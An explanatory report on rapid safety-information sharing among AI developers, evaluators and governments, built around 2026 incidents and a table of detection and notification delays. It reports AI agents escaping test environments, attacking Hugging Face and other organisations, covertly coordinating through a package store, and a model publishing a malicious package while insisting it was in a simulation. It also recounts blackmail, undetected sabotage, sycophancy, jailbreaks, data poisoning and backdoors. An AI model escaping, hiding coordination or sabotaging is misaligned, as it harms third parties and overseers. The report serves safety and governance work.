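# Rapid sharing of safety findings among AI developers, researchers and officials

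## What a rapid-sharing network is and why it has to exist before a crisis

A rapid-sharing network is a standing arrangement through which organisations that build, test or oversee advanced AI warn one another of dangers quickly enough for the recipients to act. Its members agree in advance what they will share, who will receive it, how it will be sent and what recipients may do with it. Most of the warnings concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Such a company may find a trick that defeats the safeguards on its own models and probably on its rivals' models too. It may discover that someone has stolen a model, that a new model can give real help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or that an agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) has left its test environment.

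Banks, energy companies and hospitals already exchange security warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs. AI has only pieces of such a system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs a private channel for its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that many developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start a pilot for sharing information about AI failures and near misses, as international aviation does (The Independent Singapore, *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*).

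### Who knows what

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It concludes that a handful of companies hold much of the most security-critical knowledge, and that few norms or channels govern how they share it. When one company discovers a failure or attack, the others often don't learn of it until it happens again. This is expert judgement, not based on a count of repeated failures. Several of the people who wrote the paper also work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. However, the recommendations they single out as good for its business concern testing, auditing, partnerships and standards rather than sharing.

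Knowledge also gets stuck inside companies. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

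Evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or investigate what they did, see whatever a developer opens to them. After the attack OpenAI asked two of them, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of the events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) makes clear. Warnings that came weeks earlier fell outside that window. OpenAI has since promised four evaluators much deeper access, including to source code, training data and its own engineers. Each still has its own portion, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

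- Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

All four will be looking at one company, so these agreements will not reveal whether the same fault has turned up at a competitor.

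Independent researchers, meaning academics and security specialists without such a contract, work mostly from released products and published reports. They can find flaws a developer missed, but Gekker and colleagues warn that public disclosures cover only a fraction of actual attacks, especially against targets as valuable as frontier models.

Government intelligence agencies know things about hostile states that no company can find out, but they cannot share them freely without exposing their sources. Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, but the US center depends largely on what companies volunteer, since the Trump administration cancelled an earlier requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government. Officials can also miss trends that are publicly visible. Meserole argued that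 the hacking abilities of the 2026 models followed a trend visible for nearly two years, but that policymakers had little awareness of it.

Finally, there are the organisations that run AI systems or are harmed by them, such as cloud companies, data-centre operators and, in July 2026, Hugging Face. They may have the first evidence that something has gone wrong but be unable to tell whose model caused it.

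### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes them most clearly, comparing them along four dimensions.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
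|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, ideally before anything happens | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the reports | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

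Sharing is mostly voluntary and depends on trust, while reporting usually rests on a legal duty that begins when an event meets a written definition. If the definition is too broad, the authority receives too many reports to pick out the serious ones. If it is vague, each company reads it differently and nobody can compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and other early signals to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers discourage companies from mentioning them at all. The argument is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so a narrow definition would suit them even if the argument were wrong.

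A report also does not stop an attack by itself. An authority may receive a good report and have no one on duty who can act on it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes all three processes following the attack on the company. In response, its engineers revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on their computing clusters. The company reported the attack to law enforcement. It also shared a warning with its users, advising them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The example differs a little from the three processes as defined here, since the report went to the police rather than to an AI safety authority, and the warning went only from the company to its users.

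At the time of the 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had found out by accident when its staff, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in, and OpenAI had the logs of the agents that did it. Of the two companies, only OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum's channel. A shared channel might have brought the evidence and the logs together sooner, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised what the logs meant.

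### Why the work has to come first

The Frontier Model Forum's history is the best available measure of how long preparation takes. When the Forum launched in July 2023, its founders asked it to set up secure ways to share safety information. Its members signed their agreement twenty months later, in March 2025, after the companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining the scope and legal protections, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Writing the detailed protocols and policies took another year. In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had successfully shared material, but it was still only planning to try the arrangement with companies outside its membership.

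Several kinds of work fill those months. A company that admits a weakness gives its rivals, its regulator and anyone who might sue it information they could use against it, so it needs reasons to believe that they will not. Contracts supply some of those reasons. The members' agreement, for instance, allows recipients to use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, and the lawyers of six competitors had to accept that list. Companies also face legal questions. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies tell each other, and on whether information that a company volunteers to an agency may later become public. The channel needs strong protection because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, a breach could expose everyone's weaknesses and leave the participants worse off than before. Each organisation also has to name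 a person who will receive a given kind of warning and has the authority to act on it.

Gekker and colleagues expect that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months, as models and the ways people deploy them change. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, measures the time between model generations "in weeks", in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). During a live attack, a finding stays useful for days or less. Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group testified at the same hearing as Meserole that attackers with AI can exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, according to New Kerala (2026). Even if a finding stays useful for months, a channel that took a year to draft would open too late to share the finding that prompted it.

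The Forum is a single case and the first of its kind, so a second network could copy its documents and move faster. Some warnings also don't need a contract. Before the agreement existed, the Forum was already helping to alert researchers at other firms to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had found and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. But the companies were publishing those findings anyway. It is harder to share findings that a company would rather keep private, and an engineer who calls a counterpart at a rival firm about them without legal cover is taking a personal risk.

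In 2023 leading developers told the White House that they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy a score of 50% on this point, because it said only that the company "may" or "aim to" share. The Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration of late 2026, commits its signatories to early-warning systems for serious cyber incidents and failures of control, but someone still has to write the protocols and staff the systems. The declaration is non-binding, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* notes, and the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada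 signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, organisations that have rehearsed their procedures and already know their outside contacts also respond to incidents better than those that improvise. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026 after the attack, lists centralising and strengthening incident response among the company's planned reforms.

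People who design a network before a crisis have to guess what it will need to handle. There is no settled classification of frontier AI risks, and a network designed around stolen models might work poorly against a runaway agent. This is a reason to start with a narrow scope and revise it. It also contributes to a disagreement about how to set up the network. Meserole thinks strengthening channels that people already trust is faster than founding new institutions, while Gekker and colleagues want a dedicated body, such as an ISAC for AI security. Both positions assume that the relationships exist before anyone needs them.

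### The case against a standing channel among rivals

Competitors who talk every week about their most advanced models can easily drift into discussing release dates. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, as reported in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they accept that safety talks should happen and propose a structure for them. These critics object mainly to agreements about pace. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing the technical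 details of an attack as a much easier legal case. The risk is that, without an outsider present, talks about attacks turn into talks about pace.

Secrecy is harder to answer, because a channel for dangerous findings has to be confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a non-profit's check on what companies disclose, calls the details of the Forum's agreement in practice "unclear". The Forum has since reported, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that shared jailbreaks and vulnerabilities helped its members improve their safeguards, but it gave no numbers or specific cases, so outsiders cannot verify this. The Forum also recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme should never trigger a duty to report, on the grounds that companies would otherwise share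 less. Applied carelessly, that rule would let a developer tell its rivals about a serious failure without telling the authorities. A legal duty to report such failures, whether or not the company has shared them, would avoid this.

Smaller firms have reason to fear being left out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the waiver proposal, arguing that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules. Exclusion also harms safety, because a developer that never hears of an attack method cannot defend against it. Even the US government's planned AI-ISAC would leave a gap. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with models, criticises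 the plan for covering the sectors that use AI but not the companies that develop it.

Waiting would not weaken any of these objections. In an emergency, the same few companies would write the terms, and regulators, smaller developers and researchers would have less time to object.

### Three precedents

Cybersecurity sharing centres can show how competitors keep exchanging warnings for years under fixed handling rules. But much of what the centres pass on is technical detail about outside attackers, which is far less damaging for a company to reveal than a defect in its own model. Outbreak data networks, through which laboratories share the genetic sequences of viruses, can show what persuades people who compete for credit to release data early. Unlike a virus sequence, though, a dangerous-capability finding describes something that the reporting company built and may want to sell. The financial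 rescues of 1998 to 2008 can show how officials got rival bankers into one room within hours. But those officials could rely on a central bank to lend money, and no AI authority has a comparable way to contain a model that has already escaped or leaked.

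## Deciding which findings to share, with whom and how fast

Members of a network have to agree which findings deserve a warning and who should get each one. If they send everything to everyone, engineers will stop reading the messages, and every extra recipient is another place from which a dangerous detail could leak. Four questions do most of the sorting:

- Who could act on the finding?
- How long will it stay useful?
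- How commercially sensitive is it? This covers trade secrets, but also the embarrassment and legal risk of admitting a failure.
- How dangerous would it be if it leaked?

The deadline for sharing a finding depends on how long it stays useful and how long the recipient needs to act on it. If a rival will start a training run in three weeks and needs one week to clean its data, a warning about poisoned data has to arrive within two weeks. The company sending the warning will rarely know either number, so it should assume that the recipient has less time than it seems.

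As for leaks, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes alignment practices from safeguards. Details of alignment practices, such as training a model to follow a written constitution, generally don't reveal specific weaknesses. Details of safeguards could reveal them, for example how a company monitors its models or what its classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) look for. Similarly, reporting that a model can break into a certain kind of system is much safer than sharing a record of how it did so.

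Existing lists of what to share are too short. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the 2023 White House commitments named trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Neither list clearly covers a developer's own training mistakes or faulty tests, which rivals can hardly discover from outside.

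### Seven kinds of finding

Findings about attacks on models are the easiest to justify sharing, because one attack often works on several companies' products. These attacks include jailbreaks, data poisoning (planting harmful text in training material) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off). In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to *AI Integrity*, users could then get past the model's safeguards. Any developer that collected the same repositories may have collected the same text. Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with just 250 documents. A developer is unlikely to find so few by sampling its data, and ordinary tests miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger, so it is useful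 to share the planted text or its location.

The same attack can matter much more to one developer than to another. The testing company Gray Swan tried 15 attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article citing TechCrunch, reports that the attacks had a 94.3% chance of compromising one Nvidia model and a 2.3% chance of compromising Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

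There is no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 of someone stealing a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That may be because thefts are rare, or because victims don't notice or announce them. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted still ranked deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority in AI security, and information sharing as the second.

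The closest public disputes to model theft concern companies with legitimate access. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. In December the two companies agreed on stronger protections for the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. That was a contract dispute, which a sharing network shouldn't try to settle. After a real theft, rivals would need the intruder's methods and network addresses within hours so they could search their own systems.

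Dangerous-capability results stay useful for longer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that nothing in the later attack on Hugging Face was exclusive to OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models. If that is right, one developer's result gives other developers and the maintainers of vulnerable software advance warning.

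Sharing the full evidence for a finding takes time. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download, it trained a copy for harmful tasks to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. The work was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating it. Even this review took several weeks, so a quick warning about a capability will have to be much less detailed.

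Signs of deception or loss of control matter both to the people affected and to other AI developers. In a 2026 incident described by Anthropic, its model Mythos 5 went to a lot of trouble to publish a malicious package on PyPI, where programmers get most Python software. The model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. PyPI's operators and anyone who installed the package needed to know at once. Other developers needed a description of the behaviour so they could look for it in their own models, but that would still have been useful weeks later. Such findings are also legally awkward. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

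Training mistakes are often safe to describe but embarrassing to admit. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, to the reward function that scores the model during training. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasoning. The fault also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic disclosed it, and Redwood Research responded with *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The criticism is fair, since an earlier error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. But it may discourage other companies from disclosing similar bugs.

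A flaw in a shared test, tool or supplier can affect every company that uses it, and companies that run similar tests can make the same setup mistakes. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after being accidentally connected to the internet, so they did not technically escape. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* counts them as having escaped. The label affects what rivals do next, because they should check their network settings if the connection was the problem and their monitoring of agents if the models' behaviour was. In this case they had reason to check both.

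The last kind, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, is the least like a security alert. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, OpenAI has said that its experimental training runs are increasingly automated and that agents sometimes contact staff on Slack to deal with bugs without explicit instructions. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company also says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today. Governments and evaluators could use measurements of progress from this partial automation toward full autonomy, but rivals could use them too, mainly to work out how far ahead the company is.

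The ratings below are judgements based on these cases.

| Kind of finding | Example | Who could act | Useful for | Commercial sensitivity | Danger if leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models | Poisoned text in DeepSeek R1's training data, 2025 | Developers with the same data or weakness | Days to weeks for a jailbreak, months for poisoned data | Low to medium | High for a working attack |
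| Theft of weights | No well-documented public case | The victim, its cloud provider, government, rivals facing the same intruder | Hours to days | High | Medium: could tip off the thief |
| Dangerous capabilities | Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, 2026 | Software makers, governments, developers close behind | Months | High before release | Low for the bare result, high for the method |
| Deception or loss of control | Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, 2026 | Owners of affected systems, then other developers | Hours for owners, months for developers | High | Low to medium |
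| Training mistakes | Anthropic's exposed chains of thought, 2026 | Developers with similar training code | Months | Medium to high | Low |
| Flaws in tests, tools or suppliers | Accidental internet access in Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Everyone with the same tool or set-up | Until users fix it | Low to medium | High until users fix it |
| AI speeding up AI research | OpenAI's agents raising bugs unprompted, 2026 | Governments and evaluators | Months | Very high | Medium: could intensify the race |

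### When two rivals tested each other's models

A developer can also find faults in a rival's model and report them directly. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel post (OpenAI, 2025).

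Both companies had limited access to each other's models. They worked through the API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that they wouldn't block the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already public. Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and the tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

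Anthropic's main tool was a version of Claude that acted as an auditor. It invented users and situations and held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, and another 250 of 80 turns, with the model under test. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without seeing which model had produced them. In a separate test, SHADE-Arena, a model had to complete a harmless task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. OpenAI tested whether Claude would follow its operating instructions when a user tried to override them, resist jailbreaks, and avoid making up facts or scheming.

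Neither company came out clearly ahead. Bowman and colleagues judged none of the models egregiously misaligned, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than they expected to help simulated users do harm, including planning attacks on sporting events, and usually needed only a direct request. They rated o3 as well behaved as Anthropic's best models or better on most tests, although it used blackmail in 9% of runs of one fictional scenario adapted for it. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. In SHADE-Arena, Claude sabotaged tasks undetected considerably more often than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to how well the models worked with the researchers' testing software.

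OpenAI found that Claude protected secret instructions about as well as OpenAI's best models, but was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, Claude refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers.

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, which suggests that the exercise mostly confirmed those priorities. It did value the scenarios that it would not normally have tested, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic learned about a limitation of its own software, which it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the software's tool commands in about 6% of transcripts. A bad result reported by a rival can therefore partly reflect the rival's unfamiliarity with the model it tested.

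The exercise was also slow. About seven weeks passed between the end of testing and publication, during which OpenAI launched GPT-5. The companies had exchanged results before publishing, so their engineers knew sooner than everyone else. But the models were already on sale, so the companies could not have used the tests to warn anyone before release.

Neither company has published a second round. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes a lot of organising, and they suggested that publishing test materials would reach more developers. Relations between the companies were strained. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its rule against using Claude to improve competing products. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs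 to safety-test rival models*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to trying again in 2026. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported talks on a legally binding agreement. According to Mint, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the draft excluded unreleased models and that the companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year. Rai described the negotiations as continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a claim that the talks reached the contract stage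 and then ended "for unknown reasons". His account is second-hand, but it fits the dates in the Chinese summary better than Rai's does.

Ehsan, who writes for investors, offers two explanations of his own. A company that can query a rival's model at scale could train a cheaper copy on the answers, a practice called adversarial distillation. And a company that releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing is in a much worse legal position. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". The promise not to keep data would have helped prevent copying but would not have reduced liability, because the warning would still be in the recipient's files.

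Outside evaluators already get more access than either rival did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested unreleased versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research, and Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers some unreleased models. A network should look to evaluators like these for warnings before release. Rivals can still suggest tests that neither the developer nor its evaluators have thought of.

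### Rating four invented findings

Suppose that four warnings reach a network in the same week. All four are invented:

- **Jailbreak.** A developer finds a prompt that makes its own model and two rivals' models give detailed help with a pathogen. Its logs show that a stranger used the prompt yesterday.
- **Escaped agent.** An agent gets out of an internal test through a flaw in isolation software that several developers use. It leaves a program running on a university's server.
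- **Reward bug.** A developer discovers that its training code has been scoring its model's private reasoning for two months.
- **Research speed-up.** A developer measures that its agents finish in two days a set of experiments that used to take a team two weeks.

| Finding | Who could act | Useful for | Commercial sensitivity | Danger if leaked | Recipients and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
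| Jailbreak | The two rivals | Hours to days | Low | Very high | Security leads at both rivals, within hours |
| Escaped agent | The university, the software's maker, its other users | Hours for the university, days for the rest | High | High until users fix the flaw | The university and the maker within hours, other users within two days |
| Reward bug | Developers that train reasoning models | Months, less if a run is under way | Medium to high | Low | All such developers, within a week |
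| Research speed-up | Government institute, evaluators | Months | Very high | Medium | Both, within four weeks; no rivals |

The jailbreak is urgent to share but dangerous to describe. The rivals need the prompt to build and test a filter, so the developer can't leave it out, but it can split the message. Within an hour or two, it sends both rivals a description of the suspicious requests and the name of someone to call. It then sends the prompt to one named person at each company over a protected channel. Waiting a week to arrange something safer would gain little, because at least one attacker already has the prompt. If the developer had found the prompt in its own testing, with no sign that anyone else knew it, spending a few days on a more secure handover would be reasonable. If the prompt also worked on an open-weight model, a wide alert would mostly help attackers, because nobody can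 repair the copies already downloaded.

In the case of the escaped agent, the company's lawyers will want to investigate before anyone admits anything, but the university needs to know right away which program to delete and whom to call. A message telling it this contains no trade secrets, and the facts can be incomplete. OpenAI released preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack "to help defenders understand what happened", as quoted by Common Dreams. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to cut details from a warning, but not to delay it. The other users of the isolation software can wait until its maker has confirmed a fix or a temporary workaround. If neither arrives within two days, they should be told anyway and stop using the software for risky tests.

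The reward bug is nearly the opposite case. Sharing it would help every developer and hardly any attacker, but the company that found it has little to gain from telling anyone. The company can keep its training method private and tell others only to check that no reasoning text reaches the program that assigns rewards. Sharing this within a week is a compromise, since the information will still be true in six months, but a rival in the middle of a training run is adding to the damage every day.

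The developer should withhold only the research speed-up from its competitors. They would probably respond by speeding up their own work, and they would learn a good deal from the figure about the developer's release plans. A government institute could combine it with figures from other companies and publish the trend without naming anyone. Four weeks is soon enough for that, unless the measurement shows a sudden jump.

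In all four cases the company that made the finding also rates it, and it will be tempted to exaggerate how sensitive or dangerous its own bad news is. A default list of recipients and a default deadline for each kind of finding would limit this, provided that a company has to give the network's host a written reason for departing from them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises a related worry, that pressure to publish unfavourable findings could discourage companies from looking for them, which is a reason to keep the reports confidential at first. Ratings also go out of date. Once both rivals have blocked the jailbreak, the developer can describe it to a much wider group, but if someone posts it online before then, every developer needs the full prompt that day.

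## Measuring where time was lost in the incidents of 2026

After an AI incident, two delays occur before the people who could limit the damage learn of it. The detection lag runs from the event until the responsible company knows what happened. The notification lag runs from then until the company tells those who could act. A sharing network can shorten the notification lag directly, but it can shorten the detection lag only if someone outside the company already knows something useful.

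Both figures depend on where the clock starts and stops. Here the clock starts on the day an agent first got into someone else's system. The detection lag ends when the company realized this had happened, which can be weeks after a monitoring tool first raised an alarm. Some dates are known only to the week or month, so several lags are given as ranges.

| Incident | First access | Who found out, and when | Detection lag (days) | Notification lag to those affected (days) | From knowledge to public statement (days) |
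|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| The same attack, from Hugging Face's side | 11 July | Hugging Face, 13–15 July | 2–4 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | 44–74 | 10–40 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | April (earliest) | Anthropic, 24 July | 85–114 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta's test incident | May | Meta, late July | 57–91 | Unknown | 3–11 |
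| Google's three test incidents | May | Google, late July | 57–91 | Unknown | 49–53 |

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had their first chance to notice a problem in May. Agents had begun leaving one another messages in Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran internally so that models could install software without going online. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw some of this around 26 May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test could continue.

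On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system and told JFrog about the flaw the next day. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. The incident response leaders had not yet understood what the messages meant.

JFrog heard about the flaw within a day of its discovery because people who find a software flaw know to tell the software's maker. It wasn't obvious whom to tell that agents had started to coordinate. OpenAI first made the coordination public on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune, 39 days after its on-call staff had seen the message board.

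The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July and ended on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It also wrote that it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that it had lost some time over the weekend. When its engineers tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The engineers had to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders only after the two companies had connected the attack to OpenAI's models.

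OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public post. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

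OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's responders had found the credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it worked out what had happened, and told the public on 21 July.

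Other affected parties waited longer. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described four accounts on four other services that its models had entered during the incident, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners. The agents had been using one of those accounts since 9 July. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 37 days after identifying its own models as the attackers.

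### The Medicare portal

The dates for this case are provisional. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing followed on 6 October.

The government heard after a total delay of 84 days, but how much of that was spent noticing the incident and how much reporting it depends on which day in August OpenAI found out, and that date is missing. OpenAI took 44 days to notice and 40 to tell the government if it found out on 1 August, or 74 and 10 if it found out on 31 August. An August discovery is consistent with OpenAI's update of 28 July, which mentions a few accounts that its models had entered during other evaluations but does not mention Medicare.

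If OpenAI's staff discovered the access while searching old logs after the Hugging Face attack, the delay in detecting it would be another consequence of noticing that attack late.

### One faulty test environment, four developers

Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents that all came from tests run by Irregular, a security-testing firm. Several of its staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. OpenAI also had an incident in Irregular's tests, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the tests unintentionally gave models internet access, and that one test used an invented company name that matched a real website. Some models then mistook real systems for part of the exercise and attacked them.

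Anthropic traces its own discovery to OpenAI's public disclosure of 21 July, which prompted it to review its past cybersecurity tests. The warning then travelled as follows:

- **23 July.** Anthropic starts reading test transcripts and suspends all its cyber evaluations the same day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.
- **24 July.** It has identified all three of its incidents.
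- **27 July.** It notifies the affected organisations and its evaluation partner.
- **Late July.** Irregular tells the other developers whose models were involved.
- **30 July.** Anthropic publishes its findings and encourages other developers to carry out similar reviews.
- **By 7 August.** Meta and OpenAI have confirmed their cases.
- **18 September.** Google confirms its three cases after a report in the Wall Street Journal.

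Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the intrusions, and the company was still trying to reach the third when PBS published *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. At least two therefore could not investigate until Anthropic contacted them, which was nearly four months after the earliest incident if that happened at the start of April.

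The best evidence on whether Irregular warned its other clients is its own statement. On 18 September it confirmed that it had told the relevant developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta and Google's accounts support this. Meta said it learned of its case from Irregular, according to CNBC reporting relayed in StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google was told at the end of July.

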